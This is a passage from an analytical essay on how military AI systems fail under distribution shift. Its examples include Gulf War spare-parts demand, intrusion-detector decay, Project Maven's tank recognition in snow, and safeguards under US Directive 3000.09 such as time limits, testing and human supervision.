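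A month attribute would divide those ten failures among twelve months. It would also be hard to interpret, because the aircraft move. If a part fails more often in August at a base in Arizona, the cause may be heat or dust, and a unit sent to northern Europe in August would encounter neither. Temperature and dust would be better inputs than the date, if the maintenance records included them.

### Parts demand in the 1991 Gulf War

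Zhang and colleagues warn that machine learning can't make up for the scarcity of wartime data. It's unclear whether a spare parts package based on peacetime failures would be adequate in a war. Truly rare failures, which their model couldn't estimate, may also be more likely in wartime.

A clean peacetime record proves little about a part's failure rate. Suppose a part has never failed in 3,000 flying hours. If its true rate were one failure per 1,000 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing no failures, so a rate that high is hard to rule out. At that rate, a squadron of 24 aircraft would average 0.6 failures in 30 days if each aircraft flew 0.8 hours a day, and 2.7 if each flew 3.7 hours a day.

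Those flying hours come from the 1991 Gulf War. In *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm*, Pyles and Shulman (1995) report 0.8 hours a day for fighters that stayed at home and 3.7 for those in the war. They studied how well the Air Force's peacetime plans had predicted its needs during the build-up that began in August 1990 and the fighting the following year. They found that demand was "sometimes high, sometimes low, but seldom what was predicted".

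One of their measures was the share of flights after which the crew reported a fault that needed repair before the next mission. It changed differently for different aircraft:

| Aircraft | Fault rate compared with the same type at home | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| F-15C fighter | Two to three times as high from the start | Combat patrols began at once, and pilots who expected an attack wanted every system working |
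| F-16C fighter | Lower at first, then sharply higher from October 1990 | Flying restrictions gave way to combat training |
| EF-111A jamming aircraft | Lower throughout | Crews had little feedback on whether their jamming equipment worked |

These were partly changes in reporting. An F-15C pilot who would have accepted a minor radar fault in peacetime might have insisted on a repair before a combat patrol. This is a concept shift, because the same fault now had a different label. Some EF-111A faults, by contrast, probably went unnoticed. When a specialist squadron tested the jamming equipment on 13 of these aircraft after November 1990, reported faults temporarily rose.

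Demand also changed differently for different parts. F-117A crews needed more replacement navigation systems because their flights had become much longer and required greater accuracy. Crews of two F-111 bomber types flew at medium and high altitude, so they hardly needed the system that guides the aircraft close to the ground, and demand for its parts fell. Multiplying the whole peacetime forecast by a single wartime factor would have given the wrong demand in both cases.

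Better inputs might have reduced some of the errors in forecasting demand for spare parts. *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements* compares the Air Force's usual forecast, based on flying hours, with one based on sorties (individual flights). For certain aircraft, demand for repairable parts follows the number of sorties more closely than flying hours. The choice would have mattered a great deal in the Gulf War, because deployed fighters flew about twice as many sorties a day as those at home but about four and a half times as many hours.

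The A-10 flew fewer but longer sorties, so the two methods would have adjusted its forecast in opposite directions. Pyles and Shulman found that more demanding sorties could explain the increase in A-10 faults, but not all of the increase in faults on other aircraft types. A forecast based on the right measure of use might therefore have worked fairly well for the aircraft in the RAND study and less well for the rest of the fleet.

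Pyles and Shulman had the benefit of hindsight, and they acknowledge that other explanations may fit equally well. They also doubt that the next war would produce the same pattern, because tactics determined demand. For example, crews began dropping 500-pound guided bombs on individual tanks, which created an urgent need for those bombs at one base. Adding the 1991 records to the training data would give a model only one example of a war, just as adding a single unusual summer would give it only one example of such a summer.

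### Penalties, distributions and time to failure

Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to handle parts whose failures are rare and hard to predict. The first is to change the cost function, the penalty that the model minimises in training, so that the model tends to predict too many failures rather than too few. One standard version adds a penalty of a for each part short and b for each part left over. The best stock is the smallest number of parts that covers demand with probability at least a/(a + b).

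For the part that averages two failures, a penalty of 9 to 1 leads to four spares, and 99 to 1 leads to six. But if war triples the average to six failures, a unit with four spares has a 71% chance of running short, and one with six has a 39% chance. The penalty provides a margin based on peacetime variation, which may have little to do with the size of a wartime increase.

The Air Force can also keep the Poisson distribution for these parts and accept that it will sometimes overstock them. This is reasonable because a Poisson forecast gives every part some chance of failing, which the software can weigh against the part's price. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 different parts that each fail once in 20 months on average. A model that predicts the most likely result for each part will predict zero failures each month and be right 95% of the time. But a unit that packs no spares because of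 those predictions will be short of at least one part in more than 99% of months, since the 100 parts together average five failures a month.

Survival analysis, the third suggestion, predicts the time until a part fails instead of counting failures in a fixed period. Its main advantage is that it also uses data from parts that haven't failed yet, which is valuable because so few failures are on record. For example, if a pump is still working after 800 hours, the analysis can use the fact that its lifetime is more than 800 hours without knowing the exact figure.

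Couse and Eaton tried this approach on aircraft components in an MIT student project with Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre. Their first models, which predicted whether a component would fail, gave mediocre results. They then used a Cox model, which multiplies a basic failure rate by a factor based on inputs that change over time. Results improved when they added its predictions to another model's inputs. They report an AUROC of 0.88, with 57% of failures caught and false alarms for 9% of the other components. If 5% of components were due to fail, only about a quarter of the warnings would be correct, which may be acceptable for a cheap inspection but not for replacing an expensive part.

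A Cox model can adjust for longer flights if flight length is one of its inputs and the training data include some long flights. But like the other remedies, it can't predict damage from desert sand if none of the recorded flights were exposed to it.

### Retraining during a war

The last remedy in the RAND study is regular retraining, which Zhang and colleagues say "can ensure the adaptability of these models during wartime". That claim seems too strong for a 30-day package. The unit has already packed it when the war begins, before any wartime failures occur, so retraining can't change it. A retrained model can improve only later shipments, and its value depends on how soon they can arrive. This is an inference from how the packages work, not a result of the study.

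There may also be too few failures to learn from. Suppose a part's average rises from 2 to 6 failures in 30 days. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.2 ln 3 − 0.133, or about 0.086 a day. By Lorden's formula, a detector that raises one false alarm every 1,000 days on average needs about 80 days to detect the change, by which time the package has been empty for weeks. If the failures of 100 such parts tripled together, a detector that pooled them could detect the change within about a day. In the Gulf War, though, demand rose for some parts and fell for others, and pooling hides such differences.

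Retraining also needs records, which get worse in wartime. The Air Force's main maintenance database was only partly available in the Gulf. Pyles and Shulman found that deployed crews recorded fewer maintenance actions per sortie than crews at home, even though most aircraft types had a period in which crews reported twice as many faults. A model retrained on those records could have shown a false improvement in the aircraft's reliability. Zhang and colleagues report that even in peacetime, extracting the data is a complex manual process of scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, followed by considerable cleaning. They recommend building a proper data pipeline first.

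The Air Force's own solution in 1991 was faster delivery. Units had arrived with full spares kits, and depots had sent further kits and increased production, but the units still lacked parts they needed. Parts they didn't need sometimes took up scarce space on cargo aircraft. The Air Force then started a daily cargo flight called Desert Express, which brought urgent parts from the United States in slightly more than a day. Delivery from the airport to the units took about another day. A new command centre found the parts, often by taking them from units that had stayed at home.

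A short delivery time makes the forecast much less important. In the example with tripled demand and four spares, a unit without resupply has a 71% probability of running short within 30 days. If a replacement for each used spare arrives after three days, the unit's spares have to cover only three days of failures at a time, and the probability of a shortage at any given moment is about 1 in 2,500.

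The fighters remained available at very high rates throughout the war, but fast delivery helps only if somebody has the part. The Air Force had sent nearly all its F-15E, F-111F and F-117A aircraft to the Gulf, so few were left at home to supply parts, and units with these types had particular trouble. By the end of the war, some units at home had only four working jamming pods, which protect aircraft from enemy radar, and would have been badly equipped for a second war at that moment. Pyles and Shulman expected the reserve at home to shrink as the Air Force became smaller after the Cold War.

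Retraining would be more useful in a long war, where wartime records accumulate and units receive many later shipments. Even then, the records need to stay current as tactics change.

### Air Force use in 2026

The Air Force was still using little of this technology in the summer of 2026. *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*, an article by the defence news site DefenseScoop, reports that most of its projects to use AI in maintenance were experiments or market research.

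Predictive maintenance software based on the records of older engines was already helping to maintain the engines of the T-38 training jet and the C-130 transport aircraft, and the Air Force planned to extend it to the F100 fighter engine. The Air Force was also testing tools to identify the parts most likely to ground an F-16, and expected to add AI-based maintenance to the B-52 bomber within a year. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who is responsible for bombers, called this "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice".

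These tools mostly estimate when equipment will fail so that mechanics can repair it first. They can receive new readings after every flight, so their predictions can follow a change in use more closely than a spare-parts package packed months earlier. The officials were mainly concerned about data quality. Brigadier General William Ottati said he was asking suppliers where their data came from and how they would deal with unreliable answers. However, even a supplier that describes its data accurately may have no data from a war.

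### The shelf life of an intrusion detector

Network defenders see hostile behaviour even in peacetime, since attackers are active every day and change their methods to avoid detection. In the cybersecurity volume of the same RAND series, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied two common tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malicious software, and found distribution shift in standard datasets for both.

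They recommend dividing a dataset by date to see how quickly old data lose their value. For example, engineers can train a detector on records from January and test it on records from each later month. The decline in performance gives a decay rate, which engineers can use to estimate the detector's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining.

If the decline is exponential, the shelf life is

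ln(A₀/A_min) / r

where A₀ is the initial detection rate, A_min is the lowest acceptable rate and r is the decay rate. Suppose a detector finds 95% of attacks at first and 90% three months later. Then r is about 0.018 a month. If the organisation needs at least 80%, the shelf life is about nine and a half months.

A shelf life is useful for planning gradual updates, but it reflects the average pace of past change. If criminals release a new kind of malware next week, the detector may miss it even if its shelf life has nine months left. Repeating the test from many starting dates would show how much the rate of decay varies, and the fastest decay observed would be a more cautious guide than the average.

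Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one quantity, such as connection length, in old and new data. For every value x, the test calculates the share of cases at or below x in each sample. Its result, D, is the largest difference between the two shares. If 50% of old connections and 30% of new ones lasted a second or less, D is at least 0.2.

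With two samples of 1,000 connections each, a D above about 0.06 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With two samples of a million, the threshold falls to about 0.002. A busy network can collect a million connections quickly, so the test will detect many changes too small to matter. Engineers need to consider the size of D as well as its statistical significance. The test also examines one input at a time, and can miss a change in how inputs combine. It doesn't use correct answers, so it may find nothing if attackers make their traffic look like ordinary traffic.

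Steier and colleagues found that the age of the data matters as well as its quality. Where only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the detector can become. Collecting data for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the oldest records become outdated as new ones arrive.

Research on malicious Android apps supports the same conclusion. *LAMDA* (2025), which presents a collection of apps from many years, attributes the shift to changes in the Android system, new legitimate apps and new malware families. Attackers cause only the last of these, so a detector would deteriorate somewhat even if they did nothing.

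Drift may also make deliberate attacks easier. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested Android malware detectors on data from progressively later periods, both as recorded and after small changes meant to fool the detectors. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every input slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. As the gap between training and test data grew, accuracy fell on both the original and the altered data. In some configurations, the attacks also succeeded more often. Retraining on all data up to a later date reduced the loss of robustness but did not eliminate it.

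The experiment altered the numbers that describe an app, not the app itself. A criminal has to change a working program without breaking it, which is harder, so real attacks may succeed less often than these did. The result is still a reason to include deliberate attacks in any estimate of how long a military system will stay reliable, because a detector that performs well on ordinary data may already have become easier to fool.

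### Tanks in snow

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave the US military its first chance to test its main AI project in a conventional war between two armies. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and one of its goals is to find military targets automatically in satellite and other images. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, repeats figures from Bloomberg for how often people and software correctly identified a tank:

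| | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Soldiers | 84% |
| Maven | Close to 60% |
| Maven in snow | 30% |

Snow in Ukraine cut Maven's success rate in half, even though winter is about as foreseeable as a shift can be. Giving the model the date would add almost no information, because an image already shows whether there is snow on the ground, and it couldn't make up for missing images of tanks in snow.

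The figures don't establish why Maven did worse in snow. A shortage of winter training images is the most obvious explanation, but snow can also hide a tank's outline and tracks or reduce the contrast of an image, which would make the task harder with any amount of training data. Comparing soldiers with Maven on the same snowy images would help separate these causes. If soldiers also fell to 30%, the images would be the main problem. A more direct test would be to train two versions of the software, one with winter images and one without, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones.

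If missing examples are the cause, an army can collect them before a war. Winter exercises in Alaska or Norway produce images of snow-covered vehicles, though mostly of types the army itself uses. The cyclone results suggest that examples from elsewhere can help if the conditions are similar enough. An experiment is needed to test whether training on images of snow-covered American tanks helps a model recognise Russian tanks in snow.

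The percentages also leave out false alarms. Suppose two models each examine 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are tanks, and each finds 6 of the tanks. If the first model mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for tanks, it raises about 50 false alarms, and only about one in nine of its reports is correct. If the second mistakes 0.1% of them for tanks, it raises about one false alarm, and about six in seven of its reports are correct. Both models identify 60% of the tanks, but only the second would be of much use to a soldier checking the results.

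These figures date from early 2024, so they are too old to describe Maven's present performance. York took them from another news organisation, without details of how many images the test used or how difficult they were. They are better evidence that a predictable condition can make a deployed system fail than of how much performance usually drops.

Ukraine's long-range drones face a different sudden shift when Russian jamming cuts off their satellite navigation. York cites an unnamed source who told CNN that each aircraft carries a computer with satellite and terrain data, which allows it to strike accurately despite the jamming. This fallback is useful because it doesn't depend on the signal that the opponent has disrupted. But if the drone recognises the ground by its appearance, it is vulnerable to seasonal change, since a landscape recorded in summer may look different under snow. Operators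 can prepare for snow by recording the route again in winter, but recent bombing may change the landscape without warning.

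## Safeguards for surprise events in military use

Much of what helps a hospital or a power company recover from a sudden shift is missing in a war, and relevant examples are scarce to begin with. In April 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the shortage of combat data may limit what AI decision-support systems, which help commanders combine information and choose what to do, can predict. Human behaviour is especially difficult to predict because nobody has an accurate model of it like the one physicists have for the path of a shell.

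Analysts often find out late, or never, whether a targeting model was right. They may check a reported tank against a later photograph of the wreck, but probably nobody records a tank the model missed under snow. Suppose the model detects 60 of 100 tanks and analysts confirm all 60. Retraining on those reports adds 60 examples of tanks the model could already recognise and none of the 40 it missed.

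Some errors, such as a strike on the wrong building, are also irreversible, and later accuracy can't make up for them. Average error over a year is a fair measure of losses for a shop that can misjudge demand one week and do better the next. Methods such as adaptive intervals limit the share of misses over a long period, so they offer little protection when the first miss can kill someone.

Finally, an opponent can cause a shift on purpose. Suppose a model fails under 5 of 1,000 equally common conditions. It fails 0.5% of the time if the weather determines the condition, but it may fail every time if an opponent discovers one of the five and can reproduce it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples of small changes that caused errors. Researchers got a Tesla to accelerate to 85 mph by putting tape on a 35 mph sign, and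 others got an image classifier to mistake an apple for an iPod by sticking a paper label on the apple.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) writes that autonomous systems need data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data their developers used. Battlefields are harsh, changeable and full of people trying to deceive the system, so they always vary more than any sample collected beforehand. Some failures, which Holland Michel calls "known unknowns", are therefore certain to occur but impossible to specify in advance.

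Engineers can estimate how often something new will happen without knowing what it will be. Under the standard Good–Turing formula, the probability that the next case is of an unseen kind is about n₁/N, where N is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 field trials included 20 kinds of situation that each occurred once, the next trial has about a 2% chance of producing a new kind. At that rate, the chance of at least one new situation in 200 missions is about 98%. Not every new situation causes a failure. The formula also assumes that missions resemble the trials, which they don't in a war, so the true chance of a new situation is probably higher.

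In a UNIDIR press release (2021), Holland Michel called autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" seems too strong, since soldiers and ordinary weapons also fail unexpectedly. A better reason for special concern is that an army may install the same model in hundreds of machines, so that one unfamiliar condition makes them all fail together.

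Holland Michel considers both policy and technical remedies, and UNIDIR's director recommended his report for weapons reviews and risk assessments. If Holland Michel is right about the failures, it matters whether a remedy works even when nobody described the event beforehand. A time limit can work in that case, but a test or simulation covers only what someone thought to include.

### Directive 3000.09

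The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive explicitly covers surprise events, since its definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

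The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before use. They must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Some weapons don't need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles by shooting at incoming equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover intrusion detectors or models that forecast demand for spare parts.

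In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The requirements described here come from the 2023 version, and the update may change them.

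### Limits on time and place

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input before continuing. CSET similarly advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision-support system.

Limiting how long a weapon can search reduces both the chance that it meets a surprise and the damage that can follow, even if nobody can predict what the surprise would be. If unfamiliar situations arise once every 100 hours on average, a weapon that searches for two hours has about a 2% chance of meeting one. With a ten-minute limit, the chance is about 0.17%.

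Just Security gives an example in which a short time limit on a commander's approval would matter. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. If the approval expired after 20 minutes, they would have to stop or request new approval.

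A time limit is easier to enforce than an area limit because it needs only a clock, while an area limit depends on reliable positioning, which jamming can disrupt. A rule such as "only in clear weather" works only if the system or its operator notices the fog. None of these limits helps with a surprise inside the permitted area, such as civilians sheltering in a building marked as empty. The argument for these limits is sound, but it rests on reducing exposure to surprises, not on a measured reduction in harm.

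### Tests under unfamiliar conditions

A system can look capable in testing and then fail dramatically in real use, a weakness UNIDIR (2023) calls brittleness. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) therefore recommends testing military AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. He also recommends red-teaming, in which a group plays the opponent and tries to make the system fail. He argues that American forces should expect jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons to disrupt their communications in most future operations. The directive already requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures.

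The best evidence for this kind of test comes from weather forecasting. In Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment, only a test on storms withheld from training exposed FourCastNet's failure. Before the war in Ukraine, a similar test could have shown how far snow reduces Maven's ability to recognise tanks. But such tests don't fix the weaknesses they find, and the cyclone result doesn't show how many battlefield failures they would catch.

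If tests show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. If that error never appeared in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after a shooting.

The number of possible conditions limits what tests can cover. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, snow, smoke and jamming, produce more than a billion combinations. Testing all 435 pairs is practical, but it may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Red teams search more efficiently than random tests because they look for weaknesses, though only for those they can imagine.

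Several defence and AI companies supported Daniels's report, and the Atlantic Council says it kept control of the conclusions. The companies' interest is more reason to be cautious about the report's optimistic claims for AI in jammed conditions than about its call for tougher tests, which would make more work for developers.

### Simulated and synthetic data

Engineers can simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to record and add them to the training data. The simulator also supplies every correct label, since the program that creates the scene records which object is a tank. This provides labels that wartime data lacks, at least for situations the programmers can describe.

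The weakness of training in simulation is that the simulation differs from reality. DSIAC, an information centre for the US defence community, notes that a drone moving from a dense city to a coast would receive very different sensor data. Lighting and flight behaviour may also differ from the simulation, and it is often impossible to model an opponent. A simulated enemy uses the tactics its programmers gave it, so a model can become very good at beating those tactics but learn little about a real enemy. Training in a detailed simulation can also take months or years, which is too slow for a surprise that has already begun.

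In the GraphCast experiment, false rainfall values for storms elsewhere strongly changed the forecast for Dubai. Synthetic battlefield data could affect a model just as strongly, so engineers need to check it against any real recordings they have.

### Updates and retesting

The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms with new data. After any change, they must also check that the update hasn't weakened critical safety features. This safeguard helps only with surprises that last or recur, because engineers can't correct a failure until it has happened once.

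Thorough retesting delays each update. Suppose an opponent changes its jamming every 14 days, and the defenders need 4 days to notice the change and retrain, then 6 more to test the new version. The system is then up to date for only 4 of the 14 days. Cutting testing to one day raises that to 9 days but provides weaker evidence of reliability. After 300 trials without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After only 50 such trials, they can be equally confident only that it is below about 6%.

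Recent Pentagon policy favours speed. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). This is reasonable where drones are already attacking a base, but whether it is safe depends largely on what counts as a material change. If the enemy adopts a new type of drone, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the defensive system's software has not changed.

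Somebody therefore has to monitor the conditions of use as well as the software, and the directive requires this. It seems less certain that this happens in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

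Some of these projects were at an early stage, and ten projects can't represent 300. But the division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI is also short of staff. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts for it, and only three were filled in February.

### Material reserves

With a reserve of parts, fuel or older equipment, commanders can meet an unexpected rise in demand without knowing whether it was caused by sand, longer flights or damage from an enemy weapon.

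Sharing a reserve of spare parts greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose each of ten bases normally uses two of a certain part a month, and a surprise triples demand at one of them, but nobody knows which. If failures follow the Poisson distribution, a base needs 10 parts to keep its risk of running short below 5% when its demand triples, so protecting all ten separately takes 100 parts. A central stock that can deliver to any base quickly needs only about 33, because total demand averages 24. The saving disappears if the surprise affects every base at once or cuts the transport routes.

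The evidence here comes from the Gulf War, and Pyles and Shulman don't separate the effect of the reserves from that of fast delivery. Reserves also help only with replaceable losses, so they can safeguard logistics but not targeting.

### Human judgement and the power to stop

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also show their status clearly and give trained operators a clear procedure for switching functions off. "Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation.

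The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 definition still includes weapons that choose their own targets after activation.

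Of these safeguards, only human judgement could, in principle, recognise a surprise nobody had described. A person can know from the news that a ceasefire has begun or that refugees are using a military road, even if no sensor measures either. Outside war, people recognised such changes in 2020, when experts at the French electricity supplier corrected its lockdown forecasts and nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts. They had days or weeks to work out that conditions had changed, whereas an operator defending a ship may have seconds.

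The operator needs evidence as well as time. IEEE Spectrum points out that some military systems process data on the sensor itself and may not keep the original image, so nobody can check it for signs of deception. Even if the image survives, there may be no time to look at it. Holland Michel gives Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports very few civilians in an area. The soldiers who act on the report see only its conclusion.

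Supervision can fail even when operators have enough time and evidence, because they may trust the system too much. CSET warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, especially under stress. Suppose 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and an operator who checks one carefully catches 80% of the errors. If the operator checks every recommendation, people act on a wrong one in 2% of cases. If the operator accepts nine out of ten without checking, this rises to 9.2%, close to the 10% expected with no supervision.

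Fog can also mislead the operator and the model in the same way, so a human check is less useful when the model most needs one. The Maven figures compare soldiers and software working separately, so they don't show how often a person supervising Maven would correct it.

Operators cannot always stop a system in time. If a weapon fires every two seconds and the operator needs ten seconds to recognise an error and react, the weapon will fire about five times before it stops. Jamming may also cut the link between the operator and the weapon. Daniels sees value in systems that keep tracking a target after losing contact with their operator, but this means the military case for autonomy is strongest when operators are least able to supervise. Designers can make a weapon stop automatically when the link fails, but an opponent could then disable it by jamming alone.

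Public measurements of how well supervision works in combat are hard to find. Cummings (2026) explains that militaries are unwilling to share performance problems, which makes it difficult to decide where red lines belong. She proposes learning from self-driving cars, which have produced a lot of performance data. The San Francisco blackout is a discouraging example, since requests for human confirmation backed up while cars waited in the road. A 2016 paper summarised by UNIDIR (2021) suggested that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

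### Trained operators

CSET recommends that operators learn a system's limitations as well as its abilities, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role. Units should renew their certification regularly, and each should have an officer responsible for recording and reporting errors. Under the directive, the armed services must certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgement.

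Operator training works best against known weaknesses. An operator who has seen a model fail in snow is more likely to doubt it in the next snowfall. Incident records let other units learn from the same failure. Training for unprecedented events can only teach general habits, such as looking for a second source and practising how to shut the system down.

It also has to correct both excessive trust, which is CSET's main worry, and the "reflexive doubt" that Daniels wants service members to replace with earned confidence. He draws on how Tesla and the tractor maker John Deere won users' trust. But such trust grows through repeated use under ordinary conditions, and a long run of correct results in peacetime exercises gives operators little reason to expect the same reliability in a war.

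No one has measured how much these recommended safeguards would help in a real surprise. The military could measure part of the benefit by secretly inserting unfamiliar errors into exercises, then comparing how many errors trained and untrained operators catch and how many of the system's correct recommendations they reject. The second count matters because an operator who rejects everything would catch every error.

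### Fast adaptation or binding limits

Supporters of wider military use of AI argue that waiting is also dangerous. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, which envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The stated reason is that the speed of future war and opponents' own AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines.

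Adaptation is central to this case. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which Owen West and Max Strasiser describe the goal as "a system built to adapt at scale". The military is to decide which systems to expand based on exercises, competitions and performance in combat. If an opponent changes tactics every few weeks, a slow approval process could leave soldiers with a system that was well tested against tactics the opponent no longer uses. People also make mistakes under fire, so the systems should be compared with human performance rather than perfection.

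Opponents of this approach want to rule out some uses in advance. Human Rights Watch (2023), together with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calls for a treaty and national laws that prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In the meantime, it wants transparent reviews under the directive and limited use of waivers. *Technical risks of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a paper written for the United Nations negotiations, warns that these weapons are unpredictable and unreliable. Holland Michel adds that it is hard to hold a commander accountable for a failure that no existing test could have revealed.

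The two sides disagree partly about which errors are tolerable. If systems are updated by learning from their performance in combat, some failures will first happen in combat. That may be acceptable for a drone that misses another drone, but not for one that mistakes a school for a barracks. Fast updating is therefore an adequate response to the argument for binding limits only where the first error does little harm or a person can reliably stop it. The argument for limits is strongest for weapons that search for people over a wide area without a working link to an operator, and weaker for supervised defences against incoming missiles, where a delayed response can also lead to deaths.

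A country that accepts binding limits may face one that doesn't. As of July, the United Nations had not met its goal of a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, partly because governments disagree about how to define them. Some limits also depend on the technology they are meant to restrain. Holland Michel points out that under a rule allowing autonomous weapons to attack only other machines, a weapon with incomplete data about a building could still attack the people inside. A ban on using a weapon in towns is easier to keep, because a commander can apply it before launch without relying on the weapon to recognise anything.
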